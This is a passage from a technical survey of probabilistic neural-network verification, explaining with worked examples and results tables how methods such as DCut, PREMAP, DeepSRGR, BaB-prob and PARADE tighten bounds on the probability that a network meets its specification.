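All the rules so far cut perpendicular to one input axis, but neurons rarely switch on and off along such lines. In the worked example, they switch along the diagonals of the square, so any box that a diagonal crosses has an unstable neuron, however small the box is.

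Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut along slanted planes chosen to stabilise a neuron. Their tool, DCut, takes an unstable neuron and the linear bounds on its input, and divides the region into up to three pieces:

- where the lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is active
- where the upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is inactive
- where the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive, the neuron could be either.

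In the first hidden layer the two bounds coincide, so the third piece disappears.

Hjort and Rezine illustrate the benefit with a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), for x and y between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Halving x repeatedly never completes the proof, because the box next to x = 1 still has an unstable neuron and an upper bound slightly above 1. A single cut along y = x completes it, because the output equals y on one side and x on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

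Methods such as DeepPoly take a box as input, so DCut rotates the coordinates to line up with the cut and uses linear programming to find a box around each piece. It then analyses the network in both the new and the original coordinates, keeping the information it obtains about each neuron.

In 93.5% of yes-or-no questions about ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an established tool that cuts along the axes. In one case DCut needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. DCut is also not guaranteed to terminate.

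DCut doesn't compute probabilities, and its enclosing boxes can't directly replace ordinary boxes in the sums that bound p. In the max(x, y) example, each piece is a triangle of area 0.5, and the rotated box around it has area 1. The extra area doesn't invalidate a yes-or-no proof, but including it in a lower bound on p could make the bound too high. The verifier would have to compute the mass of the piece itself, which is a polytope, as in the neuron splitting of Wang and Tsiotras.

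An exception is when the inputs are independent Gaussians with equal standard deviations. Rotating the coordinates then leaves them independent, so a rotated box has a closed-form mass and cuts can follow one fixed set of perpendicular directions. The two neurons in the worked example fit such a set, but the neurons of a larger network generally won't.

A verifier can also sum probability over ordinary boxes and use slanted cuts only to prove properties of those boxes. In round 4, for example, DeepPoly couldn't decide the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0.25 to 0.5, although all its inputs are safe. Cutting the square along x1 = x2 gives g = 1 − 2·x1 on one side and g = 1 − x1 − x2 on the other. Neither expression is negative anywhere in the square, so the whole square is safe and its full mass of 1/64 counts toward the lower bound. Together with its mirror image, it raises the bound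 after round 4 from 0.625 to 0.656. But each slanted proof requires additional linear programs, so the method is best kept for boxes that hold a lot of probability and that ordinary cuts would have to divide many times.

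## Raising the lower bound with the part of a region that linear bounds prove safe

Even with well-chosen cuts, the splitting loop uses only a small part of what DeepPoly computes for each box, because it reduces the two linear bounds on g to the numbers L and U. If L is slightly negative, none of the box's mass counts toward the lower bound on p, even though the lower linear function may be negative only in one corner.

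Wherever the lower function is at least 0, g is at least 0 too, so DeepPoly has already proved those inputs safe. They form a polytope, which is the box with a piece sliced off by a flat cut. The inputs where the upper function is negative are all counterexamples, and they form a polytope in the same way. Let a(x) be the lower function, b(x) the upper one and B the box. Then

P(x in B and a(x) ≥ 0) ≤ P(x in B and g(x) ≥ 0) ≤ P(x in B and b(x) ≥ 0).

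Adding these inequalities over non-overlapping boxes gives bounds on p. The earlier test is a cruder version that counts either all of a box or none of it.

### Half-planes in the worked example

After round 3 of the worked example, the loop had analysed 13 squares and the bounds were [0.5, 0.75]. Four of the eight squares in that round were undecided, each with a mass of 1/16. The table shows the two in the upper half, and the other two are their mirror images.

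| Square | Lower linear function | Share proved safe | Share proved to be counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both from 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 5/6 | 0 |
| x1 from 0 to 0.5, x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the square next to the origin, the first neuron is active and the second is unstable, with an input between −0.5 and 0.5. The second neuron's upper line is z2/2 + 0.25, which gives the lower function in the table. This function is negative only where 3·x1 + x2 > 1.5, a triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1/3, 0.5) that fills 1/6 of the square.

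In the square above it, both neurons are stable, so the lower and upper functions both equal g. The line x1 + x2 = 1 divides the square into a safe triangle and a triangle of counterexamples, and the verifier can count both.

The lower bound therefore rises to

0.5 + 2 · (1/16) · (5/6) + 2 · (1/16) · (1/2) = 2/3,

and the upper bound falls to 0.75 − 2 · (1/16) · (1/2) = 0.6875, which is the exact value of p. The bounds have moved from [0.5, 0.75] to [2/3, 0.6875] with no further split and no further analysis. With whole boxes only, the loop needs 93 analyses to reach a gap this small.

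Further splitting also reduces the gap faster than before. Only the two triangles are still undecided, so the loop cuts only two squares in each round. Each round takes eight analyses and reduces the gap to a quarter, whereas a round with whole boxes only halves it. One more round brings the gap to about 0.005 after 21 analyses in total, compared with 301 with whole boxes.

A rough calculation suggests why this should happen in other ReLU networks. Once the boxes are small, the linear functions are exact in any box where all neurons are stable, even if the decision boundary runs through it. Mass stays undecided only in boxes close to both the boundary and a surface where some neuron switches on or off. With d inputs and boxes of width w, the number of such boxes grows like (1/w)^(d−2), compared with (1/w)^(d−1) for all boxes along the boundary. Each box has a mass of about w^d, so the gap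 shrinks like w² instead of w. For five inputs and a gap of 0.01, that would mean about a thousand undecided boxes instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large because a network with thousands of neurons has many switching surfaces.

### The mass of a sliced box

For uniform inputs and a single cut, the mass of a sliced box has an exact formula. Rescale the box so that every input y_i runs from 0 to 1, and write the cut as a1·y1 + … + ad·yd ≤ c with all coefficients positive. (For a negative coefficient, replace y_i with 1 − y_i, and for a coefficient of zero, drop the input.) The share of the box that satisfies the inequality is

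1/(d! · a1 ⋯ ad) · Σ (−1)^k · max(0, c − a·v)^d,

where the sum runs over all corners v of the box and k is the number of ones in v.

For the square next to the origin, the inequality becomes 3·y1 + y2 ≤ 3. The corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) contribute 9, 0, −4 and 0, and the result is (9 − 4)/(2 · 3) = 5/6, as before.

The sum has 2^d terms for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs but over a billion for 30, and the alternating signs can amplify rounding errors. For Gaussian inputs, the probability of a sliced box generally has no closed form.

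To bound p from below, the verifier only needs a number that is certainly no larger than the polytope's mass. It can get one by placing small disjoint boxes inside the polytope and adding up their masses. To check that a box lies inside, it evaluates one linear function at one corner of the box, with no further analysis of the network.

### From preconditions to preimages

Computer scientists call the set of all inputs that lead to a given result its weakest precondition, and neural network researchers often call it the preimage. For the specification g(x) ≥ 0, this set is F, whose mass is p.

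Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, noted that earlier methods for enclosing a network's output can be adapted to find preconditions, but the resulting preconditions cover only some of the satisfying inputs. On an ACAS Xu network, they found such preconditions too imprecise to be particularly useful. Their own method divides a two-dimensional slice of the input space into polygons on which the network is exactly linear, which let them draw the exact boundaries between the network's recommendations within seconds. The slices showed that when the intruder was in a certain band behind and to the left of the aircraft, the network recommended a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

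*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Xiyue Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) made the imprecise version useful by splitting the input region. (Huan Zhang of CROWN is a different person, who joined the project later.) The method computes linear lower bounds on each part and keeps the inputs where these bounds are at least 0. If the specification has several constraints, each one gives a half-space, and the proved part of a box is the intersection of the box with all these half-spaces. The result is a disjoint union of polytopes, and the user can stop the method at any time.

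On nine small networks for VCAS, a system that advises aircraft whether to climb or descend, an exact method needed an average of 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds per network. The approximate method covered an estimated 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds.

### Choosing the slopes to prove the most mass

α-CROWN chooses each slope α to make the smallest value of the lower function as large as possible. That is the right aim for proving a whole box safe, but it can be the wrong aim for proving part of one.

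Suppose a single input x is uniform on [−1, 1] and g = ReLU(x) − 0.5, so the specification holds when x ≥ 0.5. The lower function is α·x − 0.5. Its smallest value is −0.5 with α = 0 and −1.5 with α = 1, so α-CROWN chooses α = 0. The lower function is then −0.5 everywhere and proves no input safe. With α = 1, it is x − 0.5, which proves every satisfying input safe.

Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the slopes α that give the polytope the largest volume. They estimate the volume by drawing random points in the region and counting how many fall inside the polytope. Gradient methods can't maximize this count because it changes in jumps, so they replace the count's 1 or 0 for each point with a smooth function that is close to 1 well inside the polytope and close to 0 well outside it. The samples affect only the choice of α, so an unlucky sample can make the polytope smaller than necessary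 but can't make it include a counterexample.

They also use samples to decide which region to split next. For each region, they estimate the volume of satisfying inputs that its polytope doesn't yet cover, and they split the region with the largest estimate. This estimate is a better measure of what splitting can gain than the box's mass, which ProbabilityBounds uses. It is near zero for a region of mostly counterexamples, but such a region still matters for the upper bound on p, so a verifier that computes both bounds needs a second list with the opposite priority.

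### PREMAP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, extended the method in three ways.

- It can produce outer approximations as well. The linear upper functions define polytopes that contain every satisfying input, so everything outside them is a counterexample. The paper notes that an outer approximation can't prove that p reaches a threshold, which is true, but its mass is an upper bound on p.
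- It has a better rule for choosing the input to cut. The earlier rule compared the volumes of the resulting polytopes, which is no help in early rounds, when every polytope may be empty. PREMAP also takes into account how close the sampled points are to being covered. On average it reached the same precision in half the time.
- When it splits on a neuron, it adds a multiple of the split condition to the linear bound. In the part where a neuron's input z is at most 0, for example, adding β·z with β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so the bound remains valid. Optimising β along with the slopes can make the final polytope larger.

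The researchers then tested whether networks meet a requirement on at least 90% of a given input region, which means proving p ≥ 0.9 under a uniform distribution.

| Network | Requirement | Polytopes | Time in seconds | Proportion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | advise "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are moving apart | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% |
| Cartpole, which balances a pole on a cart | push left when the pole is swinging left | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% |
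| Lunarlander, which lands a spacecraft | fire the main engine during a fast descent | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% |

The method stops as soon as it reaches the target, so these figures don't show how high the lower bound could go. The number of polytopes is small compared with the thousands of boxes in earlier experiments, but each input region was also limited to one type of situation.

How the software computes the volumes determines whether such a figure is a sound lower bound. The 2023 paper states that estimates from random samples can't guarantee soundness. Its algorithm uses them only to monitor progress, and once the estimate reaches the target, it computes the exact volume before giving a positive answer. The paper reported the same 90.8% for VCAS as an exact figure. A preprint of the later work, also titled *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives an algorithm that compares only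 the estimated volume with the target, although its soundness proof assumes that the volume is exact. The difference matters most for Cartpole and Lunarlander, where the reported proportion equals the target and a small sampling error could reverse the answer.

### Discarding spurious violations

Linear bounds divide a box into a part they prove safe and a part where violations still seem possible. These apparent violations may be spurious, meaning that they come from loose bounds and not from the network. In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2021), Yang, Li and colleagues describe DeepSRGR, a tool that removes spurious regions without splitting the box.

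DeepSRGR starts with an ordinary DeepPoly analysis. If this is inconclusive, it takes the linear constraints that DeepPoly has placed on the neurons and adds the condition that the specification fails. It then uses linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the box is safe. Otherwise, DeepSRGR finds the smallest and largest values that the constraints allow for each input and unstable neuron. It runs DeepPoly again with these narrower ranges, which gives tighter linear bounds, and repeats the process.

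In the worked example, every input in the left half of the square is safe, but DeepPoly can't prove it in one step. DeepPoly's lower function there is −(1 + 2·x1)/3, so a violation would require x1 > −0.5. Under that condition, both neurons' inputs range from −1.5 to 1 instead of −2 to 1. These narrower ranges give tighter upper lines, with which a violation requires x1 > −0.25, and the next pass tightens this to x1 > −0.125. The mass proved safe rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and then 0.4375, and further passes bring it closer to 0.5 without reaching it. A single cut at x2 = 0 would have been better in this case.

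DeepSRGR mainly answers yes-or-no questions, but it has also been used for quantitative robustness, which means proving that only a small share of inputs can violate the specification. The region that remains after the last pass contains every possible violation, so one minus its mass is a lower bound on p.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

All the methods in this section still scale poorly with the number of inputs. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so halving each pixel's range would produce 2^784 boxes. ProbStar avoids this by splitting neurons instead of input ranges. Splitting a neuron into an active and an inactive case also removes that neuron's approximation error.

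This is usually not worthwhile on problems with few inputs. The preprint of PREMAP compares the two kinds of splitting on three controllers with four or eight inputs.

| Controller | Polytopes, input splitting | Polytopes, neuron splitting | Seconds, input splitting | Seconds, neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin, which guides an aircraft into formation | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

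Zhang and colleagues explain that one cut across an input can stabilise many neurons, while a neuron split stabilises only one. Input splitting was slower on Lunarlander because their rule tries every possible cut.

Neuron splitting made the problem manageable on MNIST. The goal was to find polytopes covering at least 75% of the correctly classified inputs when every pixel of an image could change by up to a given amount. For changes of up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, this took 247 polytopes, or 40 when β was also optimised. For changes of up to 0.09, the polytopes covered only 16.5% when the search reached its limit on the number of splits, but optimising β raised this to 75.1%.

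These percentages are estimates, because nobody can compute the exact volume of a polytope in 784 dimensions. In another test, with changes of up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN gave no answer within its time limit, whereas PREMAP covered 100% of the region in three seconds "up to sampling error", meaning that none of the sampled inputs fell outside the polytopes. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the classifier is robust in that region.

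The mass is harder to compute than with input splitting because each split adds another slanted face. There is an exact formula for the mass of a box with one slice removed, but computing the mass of a region with 20 slanted faces requires general software or sampling.

Neurons beyond the first hidden layer cause a further difficulty because the surface on which they switch is not flat. PREMAP replaces it with a plane, and the preprint allows any plane between the linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. This keeps the polytopes disjoint, but inputs between the plane and the true surface end up on the wrong side. A bound that assumes the neuron is inactive may then not hold at inputs where it is active. To be certain, the verifier should count an input as "inactive" only if the upper bound on the neuron's input is negative at that point, and as "active" only if the lower bound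 is at least 0.

### PROVEN and BaB-prob

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, follows that rule. It builds on PROVEN, which Weng, Chen and colleagues published in 2019. PROVEN computes one lower and one upper linear function for the entire input region and never splits it. Its lower bound on p is the probability that the lower function is positive, and its upper bound is the probability that the upper function is positive. If the inputs are Gaussian, a linear function of them is Gaussian too, so each bound takes one evaluation of the error function, plus a correction for inputs outside the region where the linear functions are valid.

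In the worked example with uniform inputs, the lower function on the whole square is −1 − x1, which is never positive, so PROVEN's lower bound is 0. If the verifier breaks ties as CROWN does, the upper function is 1 − 2·x1, which is positive for x1 < 0.5 and gives an upper bound of 0.75. DeepPoly's tie-breaking rule would make the upper function the constant 1, which has a smaller maximum than 1 − 2·x1 but proves no counterexamples.

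BaB-prob starts from this pair of bounds and then splits on neurons. Each subproblem is a list of neurons that are assumed to be active or inactive. For each one, BaB-prob recomputes the linear functions and bounds the probability that an input both satisfies the specification and matches the list:

- The lower bound is the probability that the lower function of g is positive, the lower function of every "active" neuron's input is at least 0, and the upper function of every "inactive" neuron's input is negative. Any input that meets these conditions certainly matches the list and satisfies the specification.
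- The upper bound exchanges lower and upper functions throughout. Any input that matches the list and satisfies the specification certainly meets these weaker conditions.

Every input belongs to exactly one subproblem, so p lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. BaB-prob then splits the subproblem whose two bounds are furthest apart.

In the worked example, we can split on the first neuron. Where it is active, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and the lower function is −1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. The inputs in this region where the lower function is also nonnegative form a triangle of area 1/3, with a probability mass of 1/12. Continuing in this way gives the following bounds.

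| Step | Subproblems | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|
| No split (PROVEN) | 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Split on the first neuron | 2 | 0.333 to 0.719 |
| Split on the second neuron where the first is active | 3 | 0.5 to 0.6875 |
| Split on the second neuron where the first is inactive | 4 | 0.6875 to 0.6875 |

After seven analyses the gap is exactly zero, which no finite number of boxes can achieve here. The gap reaches zero in every ReLU network once all the neurons are stable, because all the linear functions are then exact. Wang and Tsiotras use this to prove that BaB-prob always finishes. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n subproblems, so it may take far too long to finish.

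Choosing which neuron to split on matters as much as choosing which input to split on does for boxes. If a deep neuron's lower and upper functions have different signs for many inputs, splitting on it leaves those inputs unresolved. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability that the signs differ the neuron's uncertainty level. One version of their method, BaB-prob-ordered, works through the network layer by layer, so each neuron it splits on has an uncertainty level of zero. The other, BaB+BaBSR-prob, uses a rule from conventional verifiers to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound on g. It then picks the neuron with the highest estimate among those whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

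### Estimated probabilities and soundness

The proof that BaB-prob is sound assumes exact probabilities. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, because computing it exactly takes too long when a Gaussian has many dimensions. The linear bounds are still guaranteed, but the bounds on p hold only with a certain confidence.

Suppose the estimated lower bound exceeds the required threshold by ε. Wang and Tsiotras show that the chance of the true lower bound being below the threshold is at most

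exp(−N·ε² / (2V + 2ε/3)),

where N is the number of samples and V is the sum of q(1 − q) over all subproblems, with q the lower bound for each. For a threshold of 0.95 and a single subproblem, a margin of 0.01 makes an error practically impossible. With a margin of 0.001, the formula allows an error chance of 34%. Splitting raises V, because errors from many separate estimates add up. With thousands of tiny subproblems, V approaches 0.96, and even the margin of 0.01 leaves an error chance of up to 0.6%.

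In over 99.5% of the successful runs, the calculated confidence was above 99.99%. This figure is less certain than it looks because the formula requires the true values of q, and the researchers substitute estimates. The formula also covers only one comparison with the threshold, whereas BaB-prob makes one after every split and stops at the first success, so it has many chances to be wrong.

Linear bounds require a bounded region, so in a test on toy networks the researchers truncated the Gaussian input distribution to a ball containing 99.7% of its mass. A proof that p is at least 0.95 for the truncated distribution guarantees only that p is at least 0.997 × 0.95, or about 0.947, for the original one.

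### How BaB-prob compares with input splitting

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with ProbabilityBounds and with their own version of PROVEN, whose code is not public. They trained classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and chose 30 correctly classified images for each. The task was to decide within two minutes whether, under Gaussian noise, the correct label scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong label with probability at least 0.95. The noise was very weak. For MNIST, 99.7% of it lay within a ball of radius 0.02, or about 0.0007 per pixel.

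The table shows the share of problems solved for some of the 22 networks. It lists the fully connected networks by number of hidden layers and neurons per layer, and the convolutional networks, which are designed for images, by number of layers and channels.

| Network | PROVEN | ProbabilityBounds | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
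| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

BaB-prob solved at least as many problems as either competitor on every network. Working layer by layer was better for fully connected networks. The borrowed rule was better for convolutional networks, where it needed as few as one-hundredth as many splits.

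The comparison is not entirely even, because the answers from BaB-prob depend on random samples, unlike those from ProbabilityBounds. Both methods also processed only four subproblems at a time, although input splitting benefits from analysing thousands of boxes in parallel. Larger batches would hardly make input splitting competitive with 784 inputs, but they might have made a difference on smaller problems.

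The researchers also adapted benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, by replacing each input region with Gaussian noise of matching size. The last column gives the better result from the two versions of BaB-prob.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | ProbabilityBounds | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
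| acasxu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 93% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting did better than BaB-prob on two benchmarks, both of which use networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, it solved nearly twice as many problems and took an average of 15 seconds instead of 64. On linearizenn, it solved every problem, in less than a tenth of a second on average, while BaB-prob took 21 seconds and failed to solve 5% of them. But input splitting isn't always better when networks have few inputs. The cersyve networks have between two and five, and BaB-prob solved all of those problems in less than half the time that ProbabilityBounds, which splits inputs, needed to solve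 92%.

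## Lowering the upper bound with regions that contain only counterexamples

The upper bound on p falls only when the verifier proves that some region contains only counterexamples. Counterexamples are rare in a network that works well, so the upper bound often stays near 1 long after the lower bound has become useful. In Li and colleagues' tanh experiments, for example, bisection had proved 77% of the probability mass safe on network 3-7 when it timed out, but its upper bound was still 1.0000.

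### Why splitting is slow to lower the upper bound

Splitting turns large boxes into smaller ones. Safe inputs usually fill most of the space, so some fairly large boxes are safe. A pocket of counterexamples with a probability mass of 0.0001 can't contain a box with more mass than that, so it doesn't lower the upper bound until the loop reaches boxes small enough to fit inside it. A loop that takes the box with the most mass first must also process every undecided box with more mass elsewhere before it reaches these small boxes.

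The shape of the pocket matters as well. Suppose five inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the counterexamples lie between two parallel planes 0.01 apart, near the centre of the cube. If the planes are perpendicular to one axis, a single box of mass 0.01 fills the whole space between them. If the planes are equally inclined to all five axes, a box with sides w1 to w5 fits between them only if

w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + w5 ≤ 0.01·√5 ≈ 0.022.

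The largest such box by probability mass has five equal sides of about 0.0045 and a mass of 1.8 × 10^−12. About 1.3% of all inputs are counterexamples in this case, but proving this for even half of them would take billions of such boxes, wherever the verifier makes its cuts.

### Shrinking a box around known counterexamples

A direct search starts from known counterexamples rather than from large boxes, and looks nearby for a large box that contains only counterexamples. *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a search of this kind for image classifiers. It cut the region with planes fitted to sampled inputs. The 2022 version, called PARADE, derives the cuts from the verifier's linear bounds instead.

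Let b(x) be DeepPoly's upper linear function for g on the current box, and let U be its largest value there. PARADE then works as follows:

1. Draw the smallest box that contains all the known counterexamples. This box usually contains safe inputs too.
2. Analyse the box with DeepPoly. If U is below 0, every input in the box is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box until the largest value of b is at most c·U, where c is a chosen number from 0 up to but not including 1. Return to step 2.

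For images, the third step solves a linear program for the new endpoints, li and ui, of each input's interval. The largest value of b over a box depends on ui where the coefficient of input i is positive and on li where it is negative, so the condition on b is linear in the endpoints. The program maximizes the total width, (u1 − l1) + … + (un − ln), over all boxes that meet this condition and lie inside the old box.

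In the worked example, suppose we know the counterexamples (0.45, 1) and (0.85, 0.35). The smallest box around them has x1 between 0.45 and 0.85 and x2 between 0.35 and 1. Its lower left corner is safe, with g = 0.1. The first neuron is active throughout the box. The second is unstable, with an input between −0.55 and 0.5, so DeepPoly uses 0 as the neuron's lower line. This gives b = 1 − x1 − x2 and U = 0.2.

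With c = 0.5, the new box must satisfy b ≤ 0.1, so the lower ends of the two intervals must rise by 0.1 in total. Both inputs have the same coefficient, so the program may raise either lower end. Suppose it raises the lower end of x1 from 0.45 to 0.55. The second neuron's input now lies between −0.45 and 0.5, DeepPoly uses z as the lower line, and the new function is b = 1 − 2·x1. Its largest value is −0.1, so the box contains only counterexamples. The mass of the box is 0.3 × 0.65/4 ≈ 0.049, and the upper bound on p falls from 1 to 0.951.

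Setting c to 0 would have finished the search in one step, because b stays above g on every smaller box. But the box would then have started at x1 = 0.65, leaving a mass of only 0.0325. Linear bounds are loose on a large box, so a cut that relies fully on them removes more than necessary. After a smaller cut, DeepPoly can compute better bounds for the next one.

Choosing c involves a tradeoff between the size of the result and the time it takes. Dimitrov and colleagues varied c on 46 search problems with scaled and shifted handwritten digits. With c = 0.45, PARADE averaged 1.6 rounds and 264 seconds and succeeded on 25 problems. With c = 0.85, it averaged 10.6 rounds and 871 seconds and succeeded on 44.

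If DeepPoly's linear bounds never got worse on a smaller box, U would fall to at most c times its previous value in each round. DeepPoly doesn't guarantee this, but the researchers found that it holds in most cases. Repeatedly multiplying U by c would never bring it to 0, so PARADE sets the target to 0 once U is small enough.

The result is sound however poor the starting box was, because PARADE returns a box only after DeepPoly has proved that it contains only counterexamples. The researchers also tested a search that replaces the proof with sampling. It produced 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5% of the sampled images were counterexamples. They then sampled a smaller box, with sides a tenth as long, in the corner of each region nearest the original image. In 14 of these corners, fewer than half of the sampled images were counterexamples, and nine of those 14 had none. An upper bound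 that subtracted the full probability mass of such regions would not be sound.

PARADE proves slightly more than an upper bound on p requires. It picks one wrong label and proves that this label scores higher than every other label throughout the box, although scoring higher than the correct label would be enough. A version designed for computing p could check only this last comparison and might keep larger boxes.

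An optional last stage replaces the box with a polytope. PARADE returns to the starting box and cuts it with planes taken from DeepPoly's linear bounds, both on the margins between labels and on the inputs of unstable neurons. It moves each plane outward until it no longer cuts into the proved box, and repeats the process until DeepPoly can prove the whole polytope. The polytope therefore contains the proved box and lies inside the starting box. This stage is slow because finding a neuron's range over a polytope requires solving two linear programs. In *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022), it raised the average time on the largest MNIST network from 880 to 5,636 seconds.

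### Adding up regions that overlap

The work on PARADE did not involve computing probabilities, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues cite it as a way to find the regions that an upper bound on p needs. The verifier subtracts the total probability of these regions from 1, so it must not count any input twice. Splitting produces boxes that never overlap, but separate searches can easily produce overlapping boxes, because two starting points may lie in the same region of counterexamples.

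Suppose two searches in the worked example return these boxes:

- A, with x1 between 0.5 and 0.9 and x2 between −1 and 0.8
- B, with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −0.8 and 1

Both regions contain only counterexamples, apart from the left edge of A, which has zero mass. Each has an area of 0.72 and a mass of 0.18. Subtracting both masses from 1 gives 0.64, which is not a valid upper bound because the true value is 0.6875.

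The overlap is also a box, with x1 between 0.6 and 0.9 and x2 between −0.8 and 0.8. Its mass is 0.3 × 1.6/4 = 0.12. The two regions together have a mass of 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.24, so the correct upper bound is 0.76.

We can reach the same figure by keeping A whole and cutting the rest of B into boxes that don't overlap.

| Box | x1 | x2 | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.9 | −1 to 0.8 | 0.18 |
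| Right part of B | 0.9 to 1 | −0.8 to 1 | 0.045 |
| Upper part of B | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.015 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

With d inputs, removing one box from another leaves at most 2d pieces. If many boxes overlap, removing each new box's overlap with all the earlier ones can quickly increase the number of pieces. The exact formula for the total mass of k overlapping boxes alternately adds and subtracts the masses of their intersections, and has up to 2^k − 1 terms.

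To get an upper bound on p, we can use any number that is certainly no larger than the total mass the boxes cover. We can add up the masses of all the boxes and subtract the overlap of every pair. This may subtract too much where three or more boxes meet, but it never overstates the total. A simpler option is to discard any box that overlaps one already counted. In the example, this leaves only A and gives an upper bound of 0.82.

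A polytope from the optional stage is harder to use. Dimitrov notes that counting the images in one is computationally hard, and gives a range for the count based on a box inside the polytope and a box around it. Only the inner box is safe for lowering the upper bound, because subtracting the mass of the outer box could push the bound below p.

### Large counts and small masses

Dimitrov and colleagues measured the size of each region by the number of images in it. They allowed each pixel of an image to change by up to a fixed amount, between 0.006 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a search as successful if the region it found held more than 1,000 counterexamples. They compared PARADE with a simpler method that shrinks the starting box uniformly. The sizes in the table are medians.

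| Network | Inputs | Successes, PARADE | Images per region, PARADE | Successes, uniform shrinking | Images per region, uniform shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 53 of 53 | 10^121 | 41 of 53 | 10^24 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 784 | 32 of 32 | 10^494 | 31 of 32 | 10^339 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 784 | 28 of 29 | 10^137 | 15 of 29 | 10^9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3,072 | 44 of 44 | 10^486 | 28 of 44 | 10^360 |
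| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 3,072 | 36 of 36 | 10^573 | 26 of 36 | 10^380 |

On two of the MNIST networks, DeepPoly's bounds on the starting box were too loose for PARADE to converge, so the researchers first had to shrink those boxes uniformly. On another MNIST network, they compared PARADE with an extended version of a 2019 method by Liu and colleagues, using the same starting boxes and about the same amount of time for both. PARADE's median region held 10^184 images, compared with 10^46 for the other method.

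The largest median, 10^573 images, is a negligible fraction of the permitted images. On that network, each colour value could change by up to 0.008, or two of the usual 256 levels in either direction. Each of the 3,072 values therefore has five possible levels, which gives about 5^3072, or 10^2,147, different images. (The true number is somewhat smaller, because values near black or white can't move in both directions.) If all these images are equally likely, the region has a probability of about 10^−1,574, so subtracting it from 1 has no practical effect on the upper bound.

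A region can have a large count and a small mass because both are products with one factor per input. Each colour value that the region limits to two of its five levels multiplies the count by 2 and the mass by 2/5.

Even a box that covers most of the range of every input can have a tiny mass. With 784 inputs, a box with 90% of the full width in each dimension holds 0.9^784, or about 10^−36, of the volume. If the inputs are pixels with 256 levels each, the box contains about 10^1,852 images.

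| Inputs | Mass at 90% of each width | Mass at 50% of each width | Width needed for a mass of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.031 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00098 | 63% |
| 784 | 10^−36 | 10^−236 | 99.4% |

Counterexamples can be common even when one box of them has a small mass. They might make up half of all inputs but lie behind a slanted boundary where no large box fits. The upper bound then stays near 1 because the box covers only a small share of the counterexamples, and the user learns almost nothing about p.

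PARADE's linear program makes this problem worse. Dimitrov describes the shrinking step as losing as little volume as possible, but for pixel changes the program maximises the total width of the intervals. It first shortens the interval of the input with the largest coefficient in b, because this lowers b the most per unit of width. If necessary, it shrinks that interval to a single point before moving on to the next input.

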